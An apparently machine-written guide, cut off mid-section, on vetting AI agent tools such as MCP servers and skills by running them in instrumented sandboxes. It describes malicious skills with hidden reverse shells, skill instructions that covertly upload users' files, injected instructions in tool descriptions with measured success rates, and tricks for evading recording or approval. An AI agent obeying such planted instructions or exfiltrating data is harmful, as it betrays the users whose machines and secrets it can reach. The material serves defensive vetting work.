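# Testing third-party agent tools in a sandbox before deployment: recording network traffic, processes and exit behaviour

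## What an observed run is, and what it looks for

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software to do things like read files, query databases and send requests to websites. Much of that software comes from people the agent's user doesn't know. One way to vet a tool before approving it is an observed run, in which a tester starts the tool in an isolated, instrumented environment and has it do some of its ordinary work. The tester records which addresses it contacts, which other programs it starts, which files it touches, how it ends and what it leaves behind. This record helps someone decide whether to allow the tool on a real machine. Malware analysts have examined suspected viruses this way for about twenty years, and the method also works for agent tools because most of them get onto a computer the same way as any other program.

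### MCP servers and skills

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside systems such as files, databases and search engines. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this standard, and the application containing the agent is its client. Some servers run remotely, on their operators' machines, where a prospective user cannot isolate or trace them. Others run locally. Under the MCP specification, the client launches a local server as a subprocess (a child program) and exchanges short structured messages with it over the subprocess's standard input and output. In effect, the user installs a command line that downloads and starts a program. With "one-click" installation, the user may never see that command, a risk the protocol's developers raised in *MCP client security requirements for local server*.

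A skill is simpler still, consisting of a folder with written instructions in a file called SKILL.md and often some scripts. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the agent keeps only the skill's name and description in its context until a request matches them. It then reads the instructions and runs the scripts through the command shell. Only a script's output enters the model's context, so a script can run on a user's machine even if neither the user nor the model has read any of its code.

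On an ordinary desktop system, a program has the same rights as the user who starts it. A local weather tool can open the user's SSH keys (the files that log a developer into other machines), saved tokens and source code, even if it needs none of them. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to warn users that servers run with the same privileges as the client. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that installing a skill typically grants it full user privileges with little scrutiny or confirmation. A skill's access also depends on the product. Anthropic runs skills on its API in a container without network access, while in Claude Code, its coding agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the computer.

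Anthropic advises users to treat adding a skill like installing software. The closest comparison is with npm and PyPI, the public registries from which JavaScript and Python programmers download packages. Anyone can publish there, and installing a package also installs its dependencies and may execute code. Many local MCP servers are npm or PyPI packages. Skills add a risk that packages lack, because their plain-language instructions can steer the agent into harmful actions without any malicious code.

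### What a running program exposes

A process is a running instance of a program, with its own memory and the rights of a particular user. Processes can start other processes, and the process tree records which started which. A process can do calculations in its own memory, but it needs a system call, which is a request to the operating system kernel, to open a file, send a packet or launch another program. The malware sandbox in *Dynamic analysis of malicious code* (Bayer, Moser and colleagues, 2006) relies on this. Modern operating systems keep ordinary processes away from the hardware so that several can run without disturbing one another. A recorder placed at the boundary between processes and the kernel can therefore capture a program's interactions with the outside, whatever language it is written in and however tangled its code.

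Recording at the boundary doesn't capture what a tool does in memory. A system-call log may show that the tool opened a key file and, a second later, sent two thousand encrypted bytes, but not what it did between the two.

Egress, the network traffic that leaves the tool's environment, deserves separate attention because stolen data usually has to travel by that route. An attacker's downloads and commands also normally arrive over connections that the tool opened.

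Recording a program while it runs is called dynamic analysis. In static analysis, a person or a scanner inspects the program's code and text without running it.

### A hostile tool, and an honest tool with a flaw

Liu and colleagues found a skill named math-calculator that was described as an arithmetic tool. One line of its script opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's that lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. A recording of a run in which that line executed would show an outbound connection that a calculator doesn't need and, probably, a command shell in the process tree.

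A tool with a good reputation can become malicious, even if its author was not hostile at the start. *Pack-A-Mal* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that versions 1.95.6 and 1.95.7 of @solana/web3.js, a cryptocurrency library with about 350,000 weekly downloads, contained injected code that stole private keys. Approval of one version is therefore little evidence that the next is safe.

A tool with a security flaw but no malicious code misbehaves only when its input triggers the flaw. Suppose a calculator server passes each expression to eval(), a function that executes text as program code. Given "2+2", it returns 4, and the record of the run shows nothing unusual. Given an expression that contains an operating-system command, the server runs the command. In another common flaw, path traversal, a file name containing "../" leads the tool out of the folder it should stay in. These are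 exploitation bugs, and agents make them easier to reach because the hostile text can come from a web page or email that the agent reads and passes to the tool, as well as from the user.

To find such a bug, the tester has to act as the attacker and choose an effect that is easy to recognise afterwards. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), which describes a system for finding flaws in MCP servers, uses effects such as a sentinel file (a harmless marker that should not exist), a spawned process, changed state or an outbound probe. It counts a flaw as confirmed only when a human analyst has reproduced the effect in an isolated sandbox.

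| Where to look | Malicious or compromised tool, on ordinary input | Honest tool with a flaw, on hostile input |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Connection to an address unrelated to the tool's purpose; fake credentials in outgoing data | Request to an address that the tester hid in the input |
| Processes | A shell or downloader that no documented feature needs | A command that the tester hid in the input |
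| Files | Reads of keys, tokens or password files; new startup entries | A marker file where the tester aimed it; reads outside the permitted folder |
| End of the run | A background process that outlives the tool | A crash or a hang; changed or missing data |

The two columns overlap, and an unexpected shell process belongs in both. The tester can tell the two cases apart mostly by what happened just before the event. If the tester asked for a sum and the tool contacted an unknown server, the tool itself is malicious. If the tester sent an attack and it worked, the tool has a vulnerability, which the maintainer probably wants to know about.

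Intent is harder to establish than either. Liu and colleagues count a skill as malicious only if it shows a listed behaviour, such as credential theft, and its implementation points to deliberate abuse rather than an incidental bug. Two of them reviewed the flagged skills by hand, comparing logs with code and documentation. Even then, a flaw that an attacker planted on purpose can look exactly like a careless one. This may not matter much for approval, since a tool that runs a stranger's commands is unfit for use whether or not the flaw was deliberate.

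### What running shows that reading does not, and the reverse

The usual argument for running a suspect program is that its code may be obfuscated, meaning changed to be hard to follow while still doing the same thing. Obfuscation does not hide the system calls the program makes when it runs. Bayer and colleagues point out that static analysis copes well with ordinary software because awkward constructions are rare in it, but a malware author can add them deliberately. One example is the opaque constant, a value that static analysis cannot determine from the code but that the program computes easily when it runs. If the destination of a jump depends on such a value, the analysis cannot establish which code runs next. Other programs arrive compressed or encrypted and unpack themselves at run time, so the code inspected is not the code that eventually runs.

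Reading a tool's source also fails when the harmful code is stored elsewhere. The Python package discordcmd downloaded a backdoor from GitHub and installed it into the Discord chat application. Analysts at Google noticed the package through its odd network requests. A reviewer who read only the package would have found, at most, the instruction to download something. Dependencies raise a milder form of the same problem, because a tool with a hundred lines of its own source may load many thousands more. An observed run tests the tool and its dependencies together. A tool's behaviour also depends on its settings. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an assessment of internet-facing MCP servers, lists runtime access control and deployment-specific configuration among the things that source code and registry entries cannot reveal.

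Code can also be ambiguous. A script that reads environment variables, where programs often keep passwords and access keys, may be loading its configuration or stealing secrets, and the same line of code can do either. A run with fake credentials can show whether the script sent them anywhere.

*Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) compared dynamic analysis, which runs the software, with static analysis, which reads its code, on nine deliberately vulnerable MCP servers. The dynamic analyser flagged all nine, while the static analyser missed the seven JavaScript servers. This pattern suggests that the static analyser could not handle JavaScript, rather than that static analysis is weak in general. Because all nine servers were vulnerable, the comparison also cannot show how often the dynamic analyser would raise a false alarm. False alarms are a known problem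 with judging software by its behaviour, because legitimate programs also open connections and start other programs (Egele, Scholte and colleagues, *A Survey on Automated Dynamic Malware-Analysis Techniques and Tools*, 2012).

Reading can cover the whole program, whereas a run covers only the code that executes, however much the tester records. The reverse shell in math-calculator is on line 32 of a short script, where anyone who opens the file can see it, but a tester who never gets the agent to call that script will record nothing wrong. With skills, coverage also depends on the agent that runs them. In the sandbox of *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), a detection system for skills, the agent chooses which of the permitted actions to attempt and sometimes declines one as unsafe. The researchers treat such a refusal as a statement by the agent, not as proof that the harmful behaviour occurred.

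Limited resources are also a reason to scan tools before running them. Liu and colleagues scanned the text and scripts of 98,380 skills and ran only the 4,287 that matched a suspicious pattern, 157 of which proved malicious. This order makes sense for a registry, but a skill obfuscated well enough to match no pattern would never have reached the sandbox. Someone vetting a single high-risk tool doesn't face that volume and can run the tool whatever the scan finds.

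### From malware sandboxes to package registries

Automated sandboxes began as a response to the number of malware samples antivirus companies received. When Bayer and colleagues presented TTAnalyze in 2006, these companies were receiving up to several hundred new samples a day, too many to analyse by hand. Two years later, according to figures cited by Egele and colleagues, Symantec averaged 4,300 a day and McAfee 12,300. TTAnalyze ran each sample on an emulated PC with an unmodified copy of Windows XP, logged its system calls, and produced a report of changed files and settings, interactions with other processes and all network traffic. Its designers chose full emulation because malware of the time already checked for virtual machines and changed its behaviour when it found one.

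The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, applied the idea to package registries. In *Introducing Package Analysis*, Brown and Wheeler (2022) announced a prototype that checks which files each package accesses, which addresses it connects to and which commands it runs. According to the documentation of OpenSSF's *Package Analysis*, a scheduler monitors the registries for new packages and sends each one to a worker, which runs it in a container under gVisor, a layer between the program and the real kernel. The worker captures system calls and network packets, and the results go into a public database.

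Vu and colleagues describe the analysis as having three phases: install, import and execute. Installation may run a setup script, importing a library runs its top-level code, and execution calls the code itself. Google reports that just installing the npm package @roku-web-core/ajax caused it to send out details of the machine and open a reverse shell. By default, the analysers allow ten seconds of execution, which is enough for code that acts immediately.

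Most of the packages they caught did act at once. In one month the project identified more than 200 malicious packages on npm and PyPI. Brown and Wheeler note that the vast majority imitated the names of other packages, sent back little more than a machine name or username, and made no attempt at disguise. Researchers seeking bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security holes, probably wrote them. The project showed that recording behaviour works across whole registries, but it was not much of a test against anyone trying to hide.

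The project's code is still being maintained, but it is less certain whether the project still scans new packages at its old scale. An automated health check by OpenSSF (2026), dated 25 May, counted 30 commits in the previous 90 days, but found no activity on reported issues and no published releases. The commits could be largely upkeep, since the repository uses Dependabot, a service that proposes routine updates to dependencies.

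An agent tool needs an agent to use it, and Package Analysis was not designed to fill that role. A local MCP server waits for messages on its standard input, so a run that only installs and starts it may record very little activity. In an observed run, the tester first prepares a disposable environment with no real secrets and no open route to the outside, and plants fake credentials in it. The tester then exercises the tool by calling its functions or having an agent follow its instructions, first with ordinary input and then with hostile input. Instruments outside the tool's control record network traffic, system calls, the process tree, file changes and the exit status, which is the code or signal with which a process ended. The tester compares that record with the behaviour described in the tool's documentation and traces each unexplained event to the code or input that caused it. Someone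 decides only after this whether to reject the tool, send it back for repair, test it further, or approve this version for the uses that the run covered.

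## Building the isolated environment and making the tool run

### Choosing which tools to run

An observed run takes effort to prepare, so an organisation with many agent tools will usually save it for those that could do the most damage. Testers commonly rank tools by whether they can start a shell, read or change files, handle credentials or use the network. Testers can learn this from the list of functions that a running server returns, or from the source code that registers them. The toolkit in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* adds up the capabilities it detects, weighted by severity, and converts the total into a risk level from low to critical.

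Selecting tools that have any security-sensitive capability rules out few of them. In *MCP-SandboxScan*, Tan, Hao and colleagues (2026) used their testing system, SandScope, to label 1,127 tools from 71 code repositories. (In MCP, a "tool" is a single function that a server offers, so one server may have dozens.) They found at least one such capability in 886 tools (78.6%). The most common was network access, which 500 tools had. Selecting only tools that could start a shell or another process (62) or that handled credentials (94) would leave at most 156, about 14% of the total.

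A stricter rule can fail because it relies on what the tool's author chose to declare. The math-calculator skill with the hidden reverse shell was described as an arithmetic tool. Honest descriptions can mislead too. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,806 MCP servers and found 787 that appeared to handle files although their stated function was something else. That figure is rough because a language model assigned the labels and nobody has measured its accuracy. Risk scores have a similar weakness. The auditing toolkit rated 92.3% of 491 samples from MCPTox as low risk and the rest as medium, although MCPTox is a benchmark of tools whose descriptions contain hidden instructions for the agent.

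A list of declared capabilities is therefore more useful for deciding what to test first than for deciding what to leave untested. Where each tool will run also matters to the order. A tool described as a calculator may need testing before a shell tool if the calculator will run on the laptop of someone who administers production servers and the shell tool will run on an empty test machine.

Testers cannot run a remotely hosted server in a sandbox, because its code runs on the operator's machine. *Exposed by Design* tested such servers only through live interaction, and fully tested 414 of the 640 servers it had confirmed. Testing from outside can show that a server answers requests it should refuse, but not what it does with the data it receives. The operator can also replace the code at any time. Some local servers are little more than clients for a remote service, so a sandbox run can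 observe only the local part and the data it sends.

### Isolation, compatibility and visibility

The tester has to run a possibly hostile program without letting it reach anything of value. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* distinguishes sandboxing technologies mainly by whether the program shares a kernel with the host, the machine running the sandbox.

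A container, such as one made with Docker, shares the host's kernel. The kernel gives the processes inside the container their own view of files, network and other processes, but a flaw in it could let a tool take over the host. gVisor, which Package Analysis uses, is a second kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles the tool's system calls. NVIDIA prefers this to a plain container but considers it potentially weaker than full virtualisation. A virtual machine gives the tool its own complete kernel on simulated hardware. A microVM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly, and Kata Containers runs each container inside one.

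WebAssembly is a portable program format that a runtime executes in a confined block of memory. The program can affect anything outside that memory only through functions that the runtime provides. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of such functions. SandScope uses WASI to give a tool access to selected environment variables and one data folder, and by default it denies or mediates network access.

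| Environment | Isolation | Which tools run in it | What a recorder can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Weakest, because the tool uses the host's kernel | Almost any Linux server, unmodified | All system calls and processes, from the host |
| gVisor | Intermediate | Most Linux servers, apart from those needing unsupported system calls | System calls, as gVisor handles them |
| MicroVM or full virtual machine | Strongest for ordinary programs | Almost any server | Network packets and disk changes from outside; system calls and processes from inside |
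| WebAssembly with WASI | Strong, with access only to what the tester grants | Programs that compile to WebAssembly, or have an adapter | Calls to the granted functions, but no ordinary process tree |

Few published servers come in a form that WASI can run, so its theoretical advantages are hard to use in practice. Even among the 30 test programs that Tan and colleagues assembled for a controlled trial, half had to run natively, as ordinary processes. SandScope also mostly ran popular servers from GitHub natively. Running a server this way doesn't contain it, so Tan and colleagues recommend putting an operating-system sandbox around it.

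Stronger isolation can make recording harder. From outside a virtual machine, the tester sees packets and a changed disk, but needs extra software to identify the process responsible. A recorder inside the machine captures more, but a tool that gains administrator rights there can tamper with it. Recording can also weaken isolation. The auditing toolkit needs privileged Docker containers because it records events with eBPF, a Linux mechanism for running small monitoring programs in the kernel. Docker removes most of its restrictions from a privileged container, so a suspect tool should not run in the same container as the recorder.

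A workable compromise is to put the tool in a container inside a disposable virtual machine. The recorder runs in the virtual machine but outside the container, and sends its logs elsewhere as it writes them. A tool that breaks out of the container may spoil the record, but it still has to escape the virtual machine to reach anything the tester cares about. *The Devil Wears Markdown* used a similar setup, with Docker containers on an Ubuntu virtual machine.

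The tool has to be installed and started inside the sandbox, whatever technology is used to build it. NVIDIA warns that many agent products sandbox only shell commands and run the commands that launch local MCP servers outside the sandbox. A tester who adds a server to such a product and relies on its built-in sandbox may have run the suspect code on the real machine before the test begins.

Red Hat recommends further restrictions for containers that hold MCP servers. The server should run as an ordinary user and be unable to write to system files. Control groups, a Linux feature, cap its processor time and memory, and a filter called seccomp blocks system calls it doesn't need. Limits on running time and output stop it from hanging or flooding the client. These settings are meant for servers in daily use, so a tester may want to loosen some of them. If a server crashes at its first forbidden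 write, the record ends there. A writable scratch folder would let it continue, so the tester could see what it does next. The limits on processor time and memory should stay, along with one on the number of processes, because a tool that keeps copying itself can stop the recorder from working.

### Fake secrets and a clean start

The environment should contain no real secrets, but an empty one is a poor test because a tool that steals SSH keys will find none, and a legitimate server may not start without an access key. Testers therefore plant canaries, which are unique fake secrets and files. Liu and colleagues used fake API keys (the codes that identify a program to an online service) and fake SSH keys.

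SandScope puts different canaries in environment variables, files and the arguments it sends to the server, so if one appears in a later reply, its value shows where it came from. If the same fake password were used everywhere, a tester could not distinguish a server that repeats its input, which is ordinary, from one that returns a secret from its environment, which may be a serious problem.

Huang and colleagues also used file placement to check whether each function stays within its task. They worked out which folders the function needs for its normal job, then put a harmless marker file inside those folders and the fake credentials outside them. A function is working as intended if it returns the marker, but has gone beyond its task if it returns the credentials. The weak point is the list of permitted folders. A language model drafts it from the server's launch settings and the function's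 description and arguments, and the system then adds any locations that the source code shows the server needs. Huang and colleagues did not measure how accurate these lists are.

A real service will reject fake credentials, and the test may then record little more than a login error. Some tools can't run without such a service. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*, built a container sandbox called GrantBox to run ten real MCP servers, some of which needed real services such as Alibaba's cloud platform. The tester can open a separate account with very few rights and no valuable data, or write a stand-in for the service.

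After each run, the tester discards the environment and starts the next run from the same saved image. Otherwise, a file or background process left by one tool could appear in the record of the next. The tester also needs a known starting state to identify what each tool changed. GrantBox uses a prebuilt image with the common language runtimes, so installing another server is quick and a damaged container is easy to replace.

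### Driving an MCP server

In an observed run of a local server, a test program called a driver takes the place of the client.

The recorder should be running before installation begins, because packages can execute code as they install. For each server, GrantBox needs the source address, setup commands, start command and environment variables. It then downloads the code and prepares the dependencies. The tester should note the exact versions of the server and everything installed with it. Installation usually needs access to a package registry, but the tester can block that access before starting the server.

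The driver then launches the server and sends it requests in JSON-RPC format, one per line. The server should write log messages to a separate channel, standard error. If it prints a greeting on standard output, it breaks the protocol and may cause errors in the driver.

The driver's next message depends on the server's protocol version. In versions up to November 2025, the driver first sends an initialize request with its name, protocol version and capabilities, and the server replies with its own. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release of 28 July removed this exchange, and each request now carries those details. A driver that supports only one style may report a working server as broken. To handle both, Model Context Protocol's *stdio* recommends starting with server/discover, a request introduced in the new version. If the server returns its details or an error code specific to the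 new version, the driver continues in the new style. If it returns any other error, or doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the driver falls back to initialize.

The driver now sends tools/list, and the server returns each function's name, description and schema, which is a machine-readable statement of the arguments the function takes. GrantBox also requests this list at intervals to confirm that a server has started properly, which is a better test than checking that its process exists.

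Finally, the driver calls the functions with tools/call, using arguments that SandScope builds from the schema. If the schema lists permitted values for a field, SandScope uses the first. Otherwise, it puts a canary in text fields, the path of a canary file in fields that look like file paths, a small constant in number fields and true in true-or-false fields. If a call fails, the driver records the error and tries the next function, until it reaches its limit on calls or time.

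These rules produce valid calls more often than useful ones. The schema can specify that a field is text, but not that the text must name an existing customer. In one case, SandScope filled a repository field with a canary, and the server returned an error because it could not access a repository with that name. Huang and colleagues used a language model to propose arguments and revise them after each response. For functions that read structured files, such as Word documents or 3D models, they placed the test path inside a valid file, because the server might reject a bare path before reaching the code under test.

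The driver has to handle more cases with newer servers. According to the earlier Model Context Protocol (2026) post on the release candidate, a schema may now contain alternatives and conditions, so a generator that always takes the first option leaves the others untested. A schema may also refer to definitions at an outside web address, which client software must not fetch automatically. A driver that did so would contact an address chosen by the tool's author, and the traffic might be mistaken for the server's own. A server can also interrupt a call with a question for the user, such as whether to delete three files. If the driver has no answer ready, the rest of the function never runs.

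When the calls are finished, the driver closes the server's standard input and waits for the server to exit, so that the recorder can capture a normal shutdown if there is one. The driver kills the process only if the server keeps running.

### Functions that look destructive

SandScope prioritises functions that list, read or report things, and skips those whose name or description suggests deleting, writing, creating, updating, installing, executing, running or deploying. Tan and colleagues give safety and reproducibility as the reasons. The caution makes sense because SandScope runs unmodified servers natively, some of them with access to outside services, and calling a function named delete_project might delete a real project.

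A filter that skips functions by name removes from the test many of the functions that made the server high-risk. A tool selected because it can run shell commands probably offers a function with "run" or "execute" in its name. The filter relies on words that the server's author controls, so a hostile author could keep a function out of the test by naming it update_cache. The filter can also block harmless functions. Under the 2026 protocol, a server that has to remember something between calls returns an identifier, which the client sends back later. In the developers' example, create_basket returns a basket number that add_item needs. A driver that skips create_basket never gets the number, so its calls to add_item will fail.

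Someone vetting a single tool doesn't need most of this caution. Deleting canary files from a disposable machine is harmless, and a shell command can do no lasting harm if the isolation holds. The main risk comes from functions that act on outside systems, such as sending email, spending money or changing a cloud account. The tester can run those against a dedicated test account or leave them out. In either case, the record should list every function the driver did not call, so that readers don't assume those functions are safe.

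### A skill needs an agent

Skills have no equivalent of tools/call. The tester can run a skill's scripts directly, but the skill's written instructions have no effect until an agent reads them and acts. The agent loads those instructions only when a request matches the skill's description, so a test request that doesn't match won't test them.

A test task that matches the tool's description may not be enough to expose harmful behaviour. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a PowerPoint skill whose instructions for editing an existing presentation end with a mandatory "backup" step. This step runs a script that uploads the file to a third party's server. The instructions for creating a new presentation don't include it, so a tester who asked only for a new presentation would probably record nothing wrong.

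The choice of agent also affects the results. *The Devil Wears Markdown* used Claude Opus 4.8, running in a container as an ordinary user with a 300-second limit. The prompt told the agent to treat the skill's files as untrusted, use harmless dummy inputs, and skip unsafe instructions while noting what it had skipped and why. This is a sensible way to gather evidence from hundreds of skills, but an agent with these instructions behaves more cautiously than one on a user's laptop, which has a task to finish and no warning about the skill. The researchers ran each skill once and note that another run might have produced different evidence.

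*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether a malicious skill misbehaves in a sandbox depends partly on the agent's cooperation. The researchers generated malicious skills, had a real coding agent load each one in a monitored container, and kept only those that misbehaved as intended. Of the skills that carried their attack in code, 94.5% passed this check, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on written instructions to the agent. Some of the failures may have been badly made attacks, so the gap doesn't measure refusals alone.

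The GrantBox experiments give a more direct comparison, though they hid malicious instructions in outside content rather than in skills. Zhang and colleagues gave four models the same tools in two working modes. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 94.6% of the time when it chose its actions step by step and 74.6% when it wrote a plan first. For DeepSeek-v3, the rate rose slightly with planning, from 85.8% to 87.8%. The same hostile text can therefore succeed in one setup and leave a clean record in another.

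A tester should use the same model, agent software and settings that the organisation will use, and record them with the results. Several runs with different requests are more useful than one long run. Running the skill's scripts without an agent also helps, because an agent may decline to run them.

### How many tools start at all

To see how often the procedure works on published software, Tan and colleagues took 100 popular MCP repositories from GitHub, ranked by stars, after excluding developer libraries, documentation and curated lists. SandScope could resolve 91 of them for testing. Of these, 35 completed a shallow scan, in which the server starts, lists its functions and responds to at least one attempted function call.

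| Outcome | Dedicated MCP servers | Related repositories | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved for testing | 42 | 49 | 91 |
| Completed a shallow scan | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Failed to build | 4 | 15 | 19 |
| Failed to start or initialise | 10 | 21 | 31 |
| Failed during a call or timed out | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The overall success rate of 38% combines two different groups. Dedicated servers usually have a clear start command, and two thirds of them completed the scan. Only one in seven of the related repositories did. These contain examples, libraries and partial integrations, many of which nobody would install as a server. The rate for dedicated servers is the better guide for someone vetting a tool, although someone testing a single server can read its manual and fix problems that an automatic scan cannot.

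Successful scans took a median of 3.2 seconds, and 95% finished within 24.2 seconds. Most of the longer times came from building and starting the server. The median excludes the 56 failures and covers a brief exchange rather than a thorough test. When Tan and colleagues later retested the 35 successful repositories with more calls, 33 ran again. They compared the network access these servers declared with the traffic SandScope observed, and looked for canaries in the replies.

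Huang and colleagues had more success with a larger group of 7,222 local open-source servers. They were able to start 86.3% of those written in Python and 72.7% of those for Node.js, the usual environment for JavaScript servers, but only 34.2% for C# and related languages, 23.5% for Go and 11.9% for Rust. SandScope also did badly with Go, completing 2 of 11 repositories, but unlike Huang and colleagues, it did better with JavaScript packages than with Python. The two studies used different samples, and starting a server is an easier test than completing a scan. Both sets of results show that a gate built around Python and JavaScript will often fail with servers in other languages.

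### When a tool will not start

A tool that fails to start leaves a record with almost nothing suspicious in it. A gate that approves any tool that raises no alarm would have approved all 56 failures in the SandScope study. A hostile author could also easily get a tool approved by making it crash in the test environment.

Most failures have ordinary causes rather than malicious ones. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026), a classification of faults in MCP projects, lists 49 issues in which a server's dependencies were missing, outdated or incompatible, and 16 in which faulty packaging or deployment kept it from building, installing or starting. Missing credentials and mismatched protocol versions can also make a tool fail.

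The verdict should be "inconclusive" when a tool fails to build or start, when a call never returns, or when the agent refuses to carry out a skill or never loads it. The gate should then withhold approval until a run succeeds, but still check whatever the recorder captured before the failure. If a package contacts an unknown address during installation, that is a reason to reject it, even if the server never starts.

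The tester can then look for the cause, starting with the author's documented start command and the required runtime version. A plausible fake key or a test account may solve a credential problem, and switching to the other handshake may solve a protocol problem. If the server still won't start, the tester can ask the maintainer or someone who already uses it. If it starts on a colleague's laptop but not in the sandbox, the tester needs to find out which difference between the two is responsible before approving it. If it starts nowhere, the organisation loses little by refusing it. If the business needs a high-risk tool that nobody can get running in isolation, the remaining options are to read the code carefully and deploy the tool with very few rights, and whoever approves it should record that they did so without an observed run.

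## Recording where the tool connects

A tester can record traces of a request at several points on its way out of the sandbox. The traces differ in what they show and in how easily a hostile tool author can avoid leaving them.

### One request, seen at four points

Suppose a weather server receives a call for tomorrow's forecast in Oslo and needs to contact api.weather.example (an invented name). It first sends a lookup containing the full name to a DNS resolver, which translates names into numeric addresses. The lookup is normally unencrypted. In a sandbox the tester can run the resolver, which makes lookups easy to record.

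Programs can also easily avoid making DNS lookups that the recorder can read. The reverse shell in math-calculator needed no lookup because it connected to an IP address written into the script. Other programs send their lookups over HTTPS to a public resolver, so the recorder captures only an encrypted connection to that resolver. Sometimes the lookup itself carries stolen data. If a program looks up a name whose first part is an encoded password, the request reaches whoever runs the name server for that domain, and no further connection is needed to send the password.

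Next, the weather server opens a connection to the address, on a port number that usually indicates the type of service (443 for encrypted web traffic). The address has to be readable, because the network uses it to deliver the packets. However, it may identify only the hosting company, since large ones serve thousands of unrelated sites from the same addresses. The recorder also captures the time and the number of bytes in each direction. A forecast request should send a few hundred bytes and receive more in return, so sending more than it receives suggests an upload.

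The two sides then set up encryption through TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. The program's opening message, the ClientHello, normally includes the name of the site, since one address may host many sites. Bortzmeyer, a French network engineer, describes a packet capture in which the name www.langtag.net is readable in the fourth packet. TLS 1.3 encrypts the site's certificate but not this name. A 2026 internet standard, the IETF's *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, hides the name by encrypting the opening message with the server's public key. A recorder can then read at most an outer name, typically the hosting company's.

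Programs normally get the key for encrypting a server's name through DNS. If the tester runs the resolver and withholds the key, an ordinary program will usually send the name unencrypted. A hostile program could carry its own copy of the key. It could also send a well-known site's name while connecting to an unrelated address, because the program chooses which name to send. The tester should therefore check that the DNS lookup, the address and the name agree.

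The content stays hidden unless the sandbox decrypts it. To do this, the tester places a proxy between the tool and the internet and sets the sandbox to trust the proxy's own certificate authority. The tool sets up encryption with the proxy, which decrypts the request and encrypts it again for the real site. The tester can then see the coordinates of Oslo, the access key and anything else in the request. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) tested SandyClaw, a commercial sandbox for skills, and reports that it decrypts traffic to look for stolen data. In GrantBox, Zhang and colleagues use an interceptor that logs the servers' calls to outside services, including authorisation steps and parameters.

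Some programs use certificate pinning, which means they accept only a particular certificate or key. They reject the proxy's certificate and end the connection. Legitimate programs do this too, so a rejection is not evidence of malice. The cause may also be a set-up fault, because Node.js and many Python programs keep their own lists of trusted authorities and ignore the authority the tester added to the operating system. If correcting the program's list doesn't help, the tester can let the connection through undecrypted and record only its destination and size. Decrypting TLS also doesn't reveal data that the tool encrypted before sending.

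### Blocking, imitating or forwarding the traffic

Blocking all traffic is the safest policy and the easiest to set up, since Docker can start a container with no network. A failed connection attempt is still useful evidence. *The Devil Wears Markdown* notes that a sandbox can preserve signs of malicious intent without letting the harmful action succeed.

In a container with no network, a packet recorder misses the tool's attempts to connect outside because the kernel rejects them before sending a packet. A system-call trace still shows the address the tool tried to reach. If the tool had to look up a hostname first, though, the trace may show only a failed attempt to contact the resolver, and the tester never learns the hostname. A local resolver inside the sandbox avoids this.

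Blocking network access can also make legitimate tools look suspicious. Nyuway's open-source MCP sandbox gives containers no network access by default. In one published run, a server for managing Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run containers) spent 106 seconds retrying a connection to its cluster before it listed its functions. The sandbox flagged the delay as possible background network activity, and Nyuway compares it to malware that stays silent before contacting its controller. A simpler explanation is that the server needed its cluster and the sandbox had blocked the connection.

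A more serious drawback of blocking network access is that a run may end at the first failed request. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined 6,309 skills from two marketplaces and ran all but three of them without open access to the internet. Static analysis suggested that 31% could send network traffic, but the runs recorded outbound requests for only 286, about 4.5%. The researchers attribute such gaps to a single session exercising few code paths. Blocking may also have contributed, because a tool can't send a request that depends on the reply to an earlier, blocked one.

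A sinkhole also shows the tester the tool's first message, which may include a planted credential, without letting anything leave the sandbox. The tester's resolver answers every lookup with the address of a machine inside the sandbox, which accepts the connection and records what the tool sends.

A sinkhole can reveal more than a real internet connection if the attacker's server is no longer running. In *Cloak and Detonate*, Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) let skills connect directly while their detection system monitored them. The system missed some malicious skills because their servers were dead, so the skills had nowhere to send the data and did nothing. A sinkhole that accepted the connection might have captured the attempt.

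Sinkholes work badly when the tool's behaviour depends on a particular reply. SafeDep's *Catching the Silent Threat* describes eslint-config-airbnb-compat, an npm package that imitated a popular set of coding rules. Its installation script contained no attack code, but one of its indirect dependencies sent a request to the attacker's server and was written to decode the server's error message and run it as code. A sinkhole would have recorded the request but could not have supplied that code, so the tester would have seen one odd connection and no harmful behaviour.

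A stand-in for a known service avoids this problem. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a test system with a fake Gmail command that lets a mail skill run its normal steps without a real account. Each service needs its own stand-in, which takes work, and the method doesn't help with an attacker's server because the tester can't guess its replies.

The remaining option is to let real traffic through. SafeDep, a company that scans open-source packages, does this on a large scale. According to its *Dynamic Malware Analysis of Open Source Packages at Scale*, the sandbox blocks the local network but allows reverse shells so that the company can observe them. SafeDep destroys the container when it reaches a hard time limit.

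Real internet access can let the tool download the second stage of an attack, but it also lets the tool send spam or attack other machines, with the tester as the apparent source. It may also alert the attacker, who has good reason to return something harmless if a request comes from a security company's address. A logging proxy reduces these risks if it limits the volume of traffic, refuses outgoing mail, keeps a copy of every exchange and uses an internet address that can't be traced to the organisation.

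For a single tool, it makes sense to start with a sinkhole and read the list of destinations. The tester can then repeat the run and forward only the traffic the tool needs for its documented work, preferably with a test account. Forwarding requests to an unknown server is harder to justify. A malware analyst may need to do this to see the malware's second stage, but someone deciding whether to approve a tool can refuse it if nobody can explain the first request.

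### Linking a connection to a process

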